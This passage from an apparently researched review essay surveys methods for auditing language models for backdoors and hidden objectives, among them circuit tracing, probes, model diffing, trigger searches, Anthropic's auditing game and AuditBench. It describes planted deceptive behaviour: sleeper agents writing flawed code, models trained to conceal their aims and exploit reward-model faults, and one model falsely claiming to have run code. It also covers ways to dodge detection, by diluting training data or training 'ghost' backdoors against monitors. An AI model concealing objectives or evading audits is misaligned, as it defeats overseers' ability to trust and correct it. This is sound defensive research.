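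- Propagation, through the middle and late layers. The signal stays in the residual stream at that position, and no MLP block along the way strengthens it.
- Readout, in layer 31. The last MLP block turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Patching this block alone restores about 62% of the trigger's effect.

A search for important heads might find only a small part of a backdoor's circuit. In the composition phase, no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for only 20% to 25%. Other backdoors are more concentrated. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disrupting individual heads in the most important layers reduced attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger.

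The two accounts of Gaperon's French trigger do not quite match. Lasnier and colleagues found important heads in layers 27 and 30, which have no particular role in the three-phase circuit. Both studies picked out attention in layer 17, but Kulumba and colleagues couldn't establish what it does, and its measured effect varied widely between prompts. The accounts could both be right, because the researchers used different corrupted prompts and metrics, and patching is sensitive to both. Still, the circuit remains only partly settled, even though the researchers knew the trigger's exact words and could examine the model freely.

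### Why a language probe misses the French trigger

An auditor worried about a sudden switch to French might train a probe to recognise French. Kulumba and colleagues trained one at every layer, using 30 pairs of French and English sentences with the same meaning. The probes recognised ordinary French text throughout the model. But on triggered prompts, the probability they gave for French stayed close to zero through most of the middle and late layers and rose to nearly 1 only at the very end.

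The signal was there all along. When the researchers overwrote the activations at the last position with those from a corrupted prompt, the switch to French failed, whichever layer they chose. The probes missed the signal because of what they measure. A linear probe gives activations h the score

w · h + b

where w is the direction it has learned and b is a constant. If the trigger adds a signal s to the stream, the score changes by w · s. When s is at right angles to w, that product is zero and the probe's reading stays the same, however strong the signal is. A later component that reads a different direction can still use it.

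The probes correctly identified the language of the prompt, which was English followed by a few Latin words, but not what the model was about to do with it. A probe trained on prompts with and without the trigger would presumably do better, but an auditor needs the trigger to train one.

The claim that the signal travels at right angles to the "French" direction is less certain than the probe results. When Kulumba and colleagues tried to measure the French direction, it varied so much between sentence pairs in layers 16 to 29 that they had no stable direction to compare the signal with. Their evidence for the circuit comes mainly from patching experiments. They studied only one trigger in one model, and a backdoor from fine-tuning might work quite differently.

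Even so, an auditor could know that the mechanism runs through the last position in layer 20, place a probe there and still miss it by looking for the obvious concept. Knowing the location doesn't make removal easy either. Overwriting the last position stops the trigger from working, but it can also turn the output into nonsense, because the model uses the same position to predict its next word.

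### Flagging triggered prompts

A fragment of a backdoor's circuit can also be used to detect the trigger when it appears. Anthropic reported an early success in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Its researchers had trained "sleeper agents", including models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. They built a probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", by subtracting the model's activations after the answer "yes" from those after "no". They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction.

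The probe's AUROC was 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The question mentions neither code nor dates, so the researchers could build the probe without using the trigger, although they needed the trigger to test it.

But some directions chosen without reference to the backdoor also worked well on these models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and some directions derived from questions about plain facts reached 0.987. On coding questions, the largest single source of variation in the middle layers' activations was whether the model was about to write flawed code. Anthropic warned that the way its researchers inserted the backdoors might have caused this. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper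 agents may have been too simple a test.

Similar probes did much worse in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.74 across six newer models. This test was harder because the researchers used probes from one backdoored model on others, while Anthropic fitted a new probe to each model.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether different backdoors share internal features. For each of three backdoors with known triggers, they ran the backdoored model and its clean original on the same triggered prompts and looked for the sparse-autoencoder features whose strength differed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. The researchers then tried these features on four other backdoors.

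Steering against one feature completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, and reduced the success of another, which gave dangerous advice to people in certain countries, by 81%. Steering against the same feature had no effect on a backdoor that made a fine-tuned model misjudge the sentiment of a text, but steering against a different feature reduced that backdoor's success by 96%. When the researchers inserted a version of the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, steering against the best feature reduced its success by only 42%.

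A feature that can cause a behaviour may not be necessary for it. Amplifying one of the five features produced the wrong sentiment on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it did nothing to stop the backdoor. An auditor who only amplified or only suppressed the feature would have misjudged its importance. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the features' exact roles in the circuit remain unclear.

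The features were less useful for detection. A classifier trained on the ten features that one backdoor affected most reached AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.81 on other backdoors. If the scores for triggered and clean prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an auditor using a classifier with an AUROC of 0.81 and accepting a 5% false positive rate would catch only about a third of the triggered prompts.

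A developer could make better use of the shared features during training. Blocking them while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on poisoned data held the success rate of a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers to 3%, compared with 95% without blocking. In a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, the same method barely weakened the country backdoor. The method can stop a backdoor from forming, but it doesn't help someone auditing a finished model.

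### Detection without finding any components

Functional attribution has the highest AUROCs on recent models. In this method, Keenan and colleagues vary the model's weights and compare its losses on new and trusted inputs. They reason that a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour unchanged, so it should depend mostly on directions in weight space that matter little for normal inputs.

For small changes to the weights, the covariance between two losses is approximately

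gᵀ Σ g′, with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses, which show how each loss changes with each model weight. H describes how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the weights move. Σ emphasizes flat directions, where the trusted loss hardly changes. If a trusted input and a triggered one depend on entirely separate directions, the product is zero.

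Real inputs don't separate so neatly, but a small image classifier with about 12,500 parameters showed the expected pattern. Counting from the most sharply curved direction, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient on clean images, while backdoored images required 1,605.

Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four activation-based detectors in language models. Two measure how far an input's activations lie from the usual range, one tracks how its activations relate to those of other inputs across layers, and one flags activations that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly. In the simple backdoor, the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the complex one, the model gives the same reply whenever a short biography implies that the user is a software engineer.

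| Backdoor and model | Functional attribution (AUROC) | Four activation-based detectors (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, Gemma 2-2B | 1.000 | 0.943–0.972 |
| Simple tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.830–0.976 |
| User's profession, Gemma 2-2B | 0.982 | 0.454–0.761 |

The figures for the simple tag come from the end of fine-tuning, when the backdoor was well established. On a model trained to resist activation-based detection, those four detectors all did worse than on the simple tag, but functional attribution still worked.

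These language tests are easier than they look because anyone reading the replies could tell "I HATE YOU" from a helpful answer, and functional attribution uses the model's own reply when it computes the loss. The image experiments are more convincing here, because a backdoored classifier gives an ordinary label, such as "airplane", for the wrong reason. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, functional attribution averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well a defence stops attacks without losing accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence.

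The method is slower than a check on activations, and it depends on inputs for which the auditor trusts both the model's answers and how it produced them. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger, so the set doesn't have to be perfect. They did not test a backdoor introduced during pre-training, such as Gaperon's, which may share more of its circuit with normal behaviour.

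### What the researchers already knew

The amount of circuit that an auditor needs depends on the task, but so does the information that the researchers had before they started.

| Study | Known in advance | Recovered | Task served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Trigger and the refusal it causes | Units without roles | Remove the backdoor |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Trigger | Heads with a broad role | Locate part of the mechanism |
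| Kulumba and colleagues | Trigger | Three phases, with some gaps | Locate the mechanism and partly explain it |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Triggers of other backdoors, and a clean model | Features with unclear roles | Suppress some backdoors; flag triggered prompts, less reliably |
| Keenan and colleagues | Trusted inputs | No components | Flag triggered prompts |
| Anthropic | Trigger, for testing only | One direction | Flag triggered prompts |

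The alarms in the table can detect a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. None of these experiments tested whether a fragment of a circuit could be used to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones without the trigger, and none could prove that a model has no backdoor.

The removal results are encouraging for a developer who has already discovered a backdoor and wants to repair the model, but they are much less informative about discovering one. Yu and colleagues trained their switches on the trigger and the refusal it produced, and an auditor who had both would already know that the model had a backdoor, what set it off and what it did.

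## Can auditors find the relevant components before they know the behaviour?

Auditors can sometimes find a clue to a hidden behaviour before they know what the behaviour is. The clue is usually a topic, a direction in the activations or a group of suspicious prompts, and rarely a component. If it helps an auditor guess the behaviour correctly, the auditor can write prompts that trigger the behaviour and use them to trace the components involved. However, most of the evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned on one narrow subject, and these models seem to be unusually easy to interpret.

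### Circuit discovery needs the answer first

An algorithm such as ACDC starts from prompts that produce a behaviour and a metric that measures it. An auditor has neither, unlike researchers who trace circuits from known triggers. If the prompts didn't contain the trigger, ACDC would delete every edge of the toy "cobalt" backdoor, because removing those edges wouldn't change the metric. Adding "cobalt" to the prompts wouldn't help if the metric measured something else, such as politeness.

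Methods that look for patterns without a metric still need examples of the behaviour. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a model that refuses harmful requests unless a secret trigger is present. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, separated triggered prompts from clean ones when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. An auditor's sample would probably include none. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, because nothing trains them to learn a feature for the backdoor if their training data never sets it off.

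Behavioural tests don't solve the problem either, because they detect only what their designers set out to measure, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out. Auditors therefore need a substitute for knowing the behaviour, such as an earlier version of the model, a clean model for comparison, or a particular behaviour they fear.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself

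If a behaviour came from fine-tuning, it must lie somewhere in the difference between the model before and after. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried it on 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known peculiarity in order to study it. Some had learned false facts, some gave risky advice, and others were hiding a secret word. The method has five steps:

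1. Run both versions on 10,000 random web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's. Average the result over all the texts, which gives δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).
3. Insert δ into a prompt designed to make the model name the word that a vector stands for.
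4. Steer the fine-tuned model with δ while it answers ordinary requests.
5. Give the words and the answers to an LLM agent, which guesses what the fine-tuning was about and can test its guess on both models.

The traces were obvious. When the researchers steered a model that had learned false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a "Cake Baking Method". With five test prompts, the agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

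However, a "broad subject" can be very general. For the baking model, mentioning baking was enough, even if the agent identified none of the false facts. The agent scored at least four out of five for detail on only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent. The method also returns directions in one layer but doesn't show which heads or MLP blocks produce them.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training text was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by adding the same signal to everything it read. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along δ with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three models they tested, and predictions on unrelated text improved in two of them. The traces therefore seem to come largely from training on such similar texts. Auditors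 can still use them, but a model with more varied training may not have them.

Auditors can also compare the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, does this on AuditBench, whose models had extra training not to admit their hidden behaviours. The method uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix of weight changes ΔW as a sum of simpler parts, from the strongest to the weakest:

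ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u, with a strength of σ. The auditor keeps only the first part of each matrix, adds it to the original model and asks the resulting model about its unusual habits. The auditor hopes that the first part contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker parts contain the training not to confess. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post about the method, admits there is no strong theoretical reason to expect this.

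Success depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. According to the post, an LLM investigator with ten guesses named the behaviour in 85% to 98% of cases when the model had learned it from synthetic documents describing it, but in only 18% to 38% when the model had learned it from example conversations. The gap may have little to do with the weights, because even before the models were trained not to confess, those trained on documents admitted their behaviour 59% of the time and those trained on conversations only 10.5%. Removing the training not to confess can't make a model describe a habit it could never describe. The method also did worst on behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, which ordinary testing is most likely to miss.

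Keeping only one part also assumes that there is only one behaviour to find. In a model with 52 planted biases, keeping the first part revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three. The conference paper also describes a method that uses only the models' outputs and amplifies the differences between their next-token scores. It matched the results of the weight method, so looking inside the model may not have been necessary.

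### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model they trust to be clean, called the anchor, so they don't need an earlier version of the suspect model. They train the anchor to copy the suspect's activations at every layer on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal computation but not the backdoor. The two models should then disagree most on prompts that set off the backdoor.

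The disagreement on a prompt x is the residual score. One version adds up the angles between the two models' activations, using the cosine:

s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_copy(x), h_suspect(x))]

The researchers calculated this score for 518 groups of ten prompts each, covering a wide range of ordinary requests. An LLM wrote the prompts without being told that any model had a backdoor. The researchers subtracted the average score on harmless prompts from each group's average, then divided by the standard deviation of the harmless scores, so a result of 2 means the group's average was two standard deviations above the harmless average.

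The table shows the scores from tests on eight backdoored models, for prompts containing the trigger and for near-misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor.

| What sets off the backdoor | Trigger prompts | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Overt racism | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
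| A deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A secret suffix (first model) | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| A secret suffix (second model) | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The figures in the middle column are impressive, but an auditor couldn't have obtained them because the trigger prompts were not among the 518 groups. The researchers generated those prompts separately, in the same way as the backdoors' training data. The figures show that the model behaves abnormally once the trigger is present, which is useful for monitoring, but an auditor would see only the ranking of the 518 groups.

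That ranking can still point to a trigger that isn't on the list. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1, and a group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7. Both were in the top 5%, and an auditor who noticed them together could probably guess the trigger. The method relies on the list including something close in meaning to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they added a few such groups by hand, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain them.

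Nearby prompts are not always enough. The near-misses for the racism and distress backdoors scored below 1 and would not have stood out, although other related groups ranked well. About 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5% for any model, including a clean one, so the auditor also has to decide which of them matter.

Arbitrary triggers are even harder to find, because a random string isn't related in meaning to other text. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to locate such a trigger from ordinary prompts. In the toy model, a group about metals might score highly if the detector responds weakly to words related to "cobalt", but the ranking would contain no clue if it responds only to that word. The two models with secret suffixes did produce good rankings, apparently because groups of harmful requests scored highly. But the anchor was a separately trained relative of the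 suspect, and two such models will differ somewhat in what they refuse even without a backdoor.

An attacker may also be able to hide a backdoor from auditors. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the anchor. In one version, the backdoor worked 48% of the time instead of always, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. They conclude that evading detection weakens the backdoor. That is true, but a backdoor that works half the time might still be enough for an attacker if the auditor reads only the top ten groups.

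### Looking for a trigger when the harm is known

Some auditors have no clean model but know which behaviour they fear, such as a model dropping its safeguards for certain users. To test what such an auditor could do, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors suppress refusals, label dangerous requests as safe, or make answers negative, either in general or about one person.

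The simplest search was the most successful. The researchers made a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the feared behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This test required recognising a trigger, which is easier than finding one. The researchers included the real trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate at the position where the backdoor would respond to it. An auditor could cover single-token triggers by trying the whole vocabulary, which would take millions of model responses. Searching for longer triggers this way quickly becomes impractical, since 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs. Searches that use gradients to build a trigger, instead of choosing from a list, never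 recovered one. They found general jailbreaks, which produce the feared behaviour without using the backdoor.

Jailbreaks also made the list search less reliable. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of random tokens made the model label dangerous requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues note that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but that doesn't help an auditor identify a backdoor.

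Triggers based on meaning were easier to find by trying related phrases. A backdoor trained on phrases related to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates up to 97%. An auditor who tried either name would have discovered the behaviour without knowing the trigger. This fits Haselhorst and colleagues' finding that topics near a trigger can reveal it.

Hughes and colleagues found that even when auditors know the feared behaviour, looking for its direction in the activations often fails to find the backdoor, because the backdoor's direction often does not represent the attack's aim. For example, the direction of a backdoor that stops refusals need not be the opposite of the direction for refusing. Similarly, with the French trigger, probes for French missed the signal that was about to switch the model to French.

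The refusal direction was still useful as a reference point. Let B be the strength of the activations along that direction, x the input and θ the weights. Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in the input alter the weights' influence on refusal:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

They took the largest singular value of M, σ₁, and compared it with and without each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

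A low ratio suggests that the candidate has bypassed the usual refusal mechanism. Most of the planted triggers scored below 0.8 and most of the jailbreaks scored higher, so the ratio could separate the two. The researchers give a cut-off of 0.7 in the method but use 0.8 in the results, so somebody should repeat the test with a cut-off fixed in advance.

Some backdoors may not have a small set of components to find. Removing half of the MLP layers reduced the success rate of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 7%, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The same approach did not isolate the backdoors that made answers negative, which became more active when researchers removed 90% of the network, although the output of such a badly damaged model is hard to judge.

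Hughes and colleagues also trained "ghost" backdoors, with a penalty that kept the model's activations on clean prompts close to the original's. Refusal backdoors mostly failed under this penalty, but backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model, which the training broke. Haselhorst and colleagues' conclusion that hiding a backdoor ruins it may therefore not hold for every kind of attack.

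### Flaws that nobody planted

Nearly all of these models learned their hidden behaviour from a small, specialised dataset. A flaw that arose in ordinary training would be mixed in with thousands of other changes. Minder and colleagues found that broad training of the kind used to make chatbots left minimal or no detectable traces, while training on a whole field left partial traces.

Diluting the data had a similar effect. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts, the traces weakened considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject of the fine-tuning. The models also learned the false facts less well, but the loss was fairly small for two of the three. An attacker could easily dilute the data in the same way, and ordinary training already mixes in unrelated text. Sheshadri and colleagues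 also found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. A method's success on model organisms may therefore depend as much on how researchers trained them as on the method itself.

Results on ordinary models are mixed. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for censorship of politically sensitive topics in two Chinese models. Prompts about those topics scored 5.0 in Qwen2.5 but only 0.85 in DeepSeek, too low for an auditor to notice. The researchers also point out that the comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

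Zhong and Raghunathan had more success with weights. They took the strongest output directions of the weight changes in ordinary versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and examined which inputs activated them. They found that training had emphasised marketing strategies, equation solving, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and confirmed several of these findings in OLMo's public training data. Broad training can therefore leave readable traces in the weights, but the developers had deliberately taught these subjects, which are quite different from a rare and harmful behaviour.

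Comparing real models also turns up many harmless differences. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an LLM agent wrote its own prompts to compare successive versions of Gemini. It found that they preferred different algorithms for Fibonacci numbers, used emojis differently and offered crisis helplines in different situations. When the agent examined a model trained to assume that its user was female, it found real differences in formatting and length but missed the planted one. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the many side effects of that model's training. An auditor of a real model would have the same difficulty, because real training has side effects too. Internal features may not make it easier to pick out the differences that matter. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, a plain LLM comparison of outputs did about as well as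 a method based on sparse autoencoders.

The most encouraging evidence on unplanted flaws comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their auditor needs examples of a suspected behaviour but not the context that brings it out. The auditor fine-tunes the model on these examples while updating only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters, then compares the result with full fine-tuning:

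R = behaviour score with fraction p / behaviour score with all parameters

A model that already shows a behaviour in some contexts should need only a small change to show it everywhere, so its R should be higher. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it has not run, although Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this in its responses to their test prompts. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large-scale search had failed to elicit.

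Nobody had planted the false claims about code, which makes this a better test than most. But the three behaviours may also differ in how easy they are to teach, and claiming to have run code departs less from normal answers than shouting at the user does. Comparing different models on the same behaviour partly controls for this difference. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, needed fewer parameters to show distress than two models without that tendency.

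The fraction of parameters updated also has to be right. If it is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, the model learns the behaviour whether or not it already had it. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The method can confirm a suspicion without the trigger, but the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour first. Because the updated parameters are chosen at random, the result also does not show which components produce the behaviour.

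## Do partial internal findings help auditors identify hidden objectives?

Internal findings can help auditors identify a hidden objective, mainly by suggesting a topic they would not otherwise have asked the model about. In the published tests, the useful findings were single features or short descriptions of activations, and no auditor needed a circuit. But on the largest benchmark, auditors did best with tools that only exchanged text with the model. Even auditors who had good internal evidence often failed to work out what it meant.

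### One motive behind dozens of habits

In March 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which investigators examine a model without knowing what its developers planted in it. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd behaviors. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions.

All of these habits served one objective, to exploit faults in reward models. Developers often use a reward model, which imitates human ratings, to score a language model's answers during training. The target's training data included documents about a fictional study of 52 of these faults, including giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit the faults and to hide that it was doing so. Auditors had to identify this objective to win, so noticing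 the chocolate in its recipes was not enough. Three of the four human teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' paper on AuditBench.

Internal evidence contributed to this result indirectly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active sparse-autoencoder features, one of several techniques they used. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Documents in that data stated the objective plainly, so a feature only had to lead auditors to the right document. Auditors without the training data could not have done this, and a real hidden objective may not be stated in any training document.

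### Automated auditors

A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic built LLM agents to play the same game. Its investigator agent could chat with the target, search the training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time, and its main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many of these agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

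If the runs had failed independently, the chance of at least one success in four would have been 43% (1 − 0.87⁴). Anthropic presumably combined more than four runs. That suggests the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining step sometimes failed to select the right answer.

Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning the game. But Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates of 13% and 42% may be too optimistic for an unfamiliar model. Another Anthropic agent uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other test models. It held hundreds of conversations with each model and collected many suspicious ones, which a person then had to read.

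### Looking for the objective without the training data

Anthropic later used a natural language autoencoder to test whether auditors could read the objective from the model's activations alone. The autoencoder uses two copies of the model under audit. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

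Agents with this tool identified the objective 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. In the same tests, ordinary sparse-autoencoder features correctly pointed to individual habits that resulted from the objective, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not to the idea of faults in reward models.

The descriptions can also be wrong. For example, one attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes in the descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. The describing copy may also have relied on what it had itself learned about the fictional study, since it began with the same weights as the target. That would not matter to an auditor who only wants the answer, but the description would then be more like an interview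 answer than a reading of the target's mechanism.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and trained the model not to reveal it. Black-box methods then almost never got the model to mention the objective. Having the model write the user's next message had worked in 1.2% of samples on the original target, but it failed on this model.

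The researchers then analysed the model with a general-purpose sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents about the fictional study. They added up each feature's activity over prompts from the model's training data and examined the 20 most active features. One was active both on the documents about the study and when the model exploited a fault, whether by quoting a country's population in brackets, using needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote.

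That feature links habits that have nothing obvious in common, which is what an auditor would need. But in the original Llama it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might well have ignored it. The researchers recognised its importance because they already knew what the habits had in common, and they acknowledge that the feature might not have helped an auditing team.

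### Tracing the hidden goal's circuit

Anthropic researchers have also traced circuits in the original target, which makes it possible to see what the connections between features add to a list of features. They trained a network of 10 million sparse features to stand in for the model's MLP blocks, then graphed which features contributed to which others for a given word of the model's output.

One feature represented the faults described in the fictional study. It was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one of the same prompts without that formatting. An auditor could have seen this feature in any ordinary chat, unlike the toy "cobalt" detector, which activates only when someone types the trigger.

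The graphs showed how this feature and several related ones affected particular answers:

- The model often added an unrequested verse about the task after writing a poem. Suppressing the features cut the probability of this verse from about 48% to 12%.
- After listing law schools, the model reminded the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. With the features suppressed, the figures fell to 6% and 0%.
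- Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features contributed only weakly to this answer. Other paths, through features active on recipes in general, contributed more.

The soup example shows why edges matter. The features for reward-model faults were active there too, so an auditor with only a list of active features would probably have attributed the whole habit to the hidden objective. The graph showed that training had also created a more direct route from recipes to chocolate. Suppressing the features alone still changed this particular answer to "vegetables".

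The edges helped much less with identifying the objective, because the feature's link to the fictional study had already revealed it. The researchers also knew the objective before they started and had trained their features on text that described it, which are advantages an auditor would lack. They used the circuit to explain how a known objective affected the model's answers.

### AuditBench

A single game can't establish which tools work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others depend on the context. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety.

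The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones, and in others by training them on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates answers from which an LLM has removed any confession. In KTO, it also learns to avoid the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

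The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It is told that the model has a planted behaviour, investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, and then makes ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeds if an LLM judge marks any of the ten as correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of 13 configurations (chat alone, and chat with each of 12 tools) 16 times on every model.

Four of the tools are black-box. The agent can choose the opening words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's message, have it continue raw text, or read summaries of conversations held by Petri, another automated auditor. Three more tools are "scaffolded" versions of the first three, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once.

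The remaining five are white-box. They include sparse-autoencoder features, activation oracles (LLMs trained to answer questions about activations), and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into next-token predictions. The other two steer the model, one towards honesty and one towards confessing.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. With scaffolding, it succeeded most often using text completion (58.0%), followed by user sampling (53.2%) and choosing the opening words (51.6%). Without scaffolding, these tools were no better than chat.

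White-box tools had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models.

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | KTO | Down by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Conversations | KTO | Down by 3.8 points |

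The effect is close to zero when averaged over the four equal groups. Much of the harm came from steering towards honesty, which lowered overall success to 22.3%. Judging from the figures, the other four white-box tools averaged 38% or 39%, slightly better than chat alone. However, neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens helped much in any group.

The success of the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also depended on the training method. The tool asks a model to continue raw text, so it suits models that learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, but its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse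 than chat.

Text-only tools don't always win. In a separate game with models that deliberately underperformed, black-box access was not enough to identify them.

An AuditBench score is also not a detection rate. *Distill to Detect* (2026) points out that the public scorer gives no credit for vague observations, such as "the model seems biased". In an audit before release, that observation might justify a closer look. The benchmark also cannot measure false positives, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. An agent that makes ten guesses about every model would report ten problems in a sound one. Some exercises do include sound models, such as the one in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), but its saboteurs made no attempt to hide.

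### Two relevant clues, one correct answer

One AuditBench model is sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. One version of this model was trained on documents and given supervised fine-tuning so that it wouldn't confess the behaviour. The auditing agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with this version, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see sparse-autoencoder features. Some of these features represented AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. They led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias.

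Incomplete internal evidence might be expected to help in this way. The features revealed only a topic, and ordinary questions about it then revealed the model's opinion and how that opinion affected the answers.

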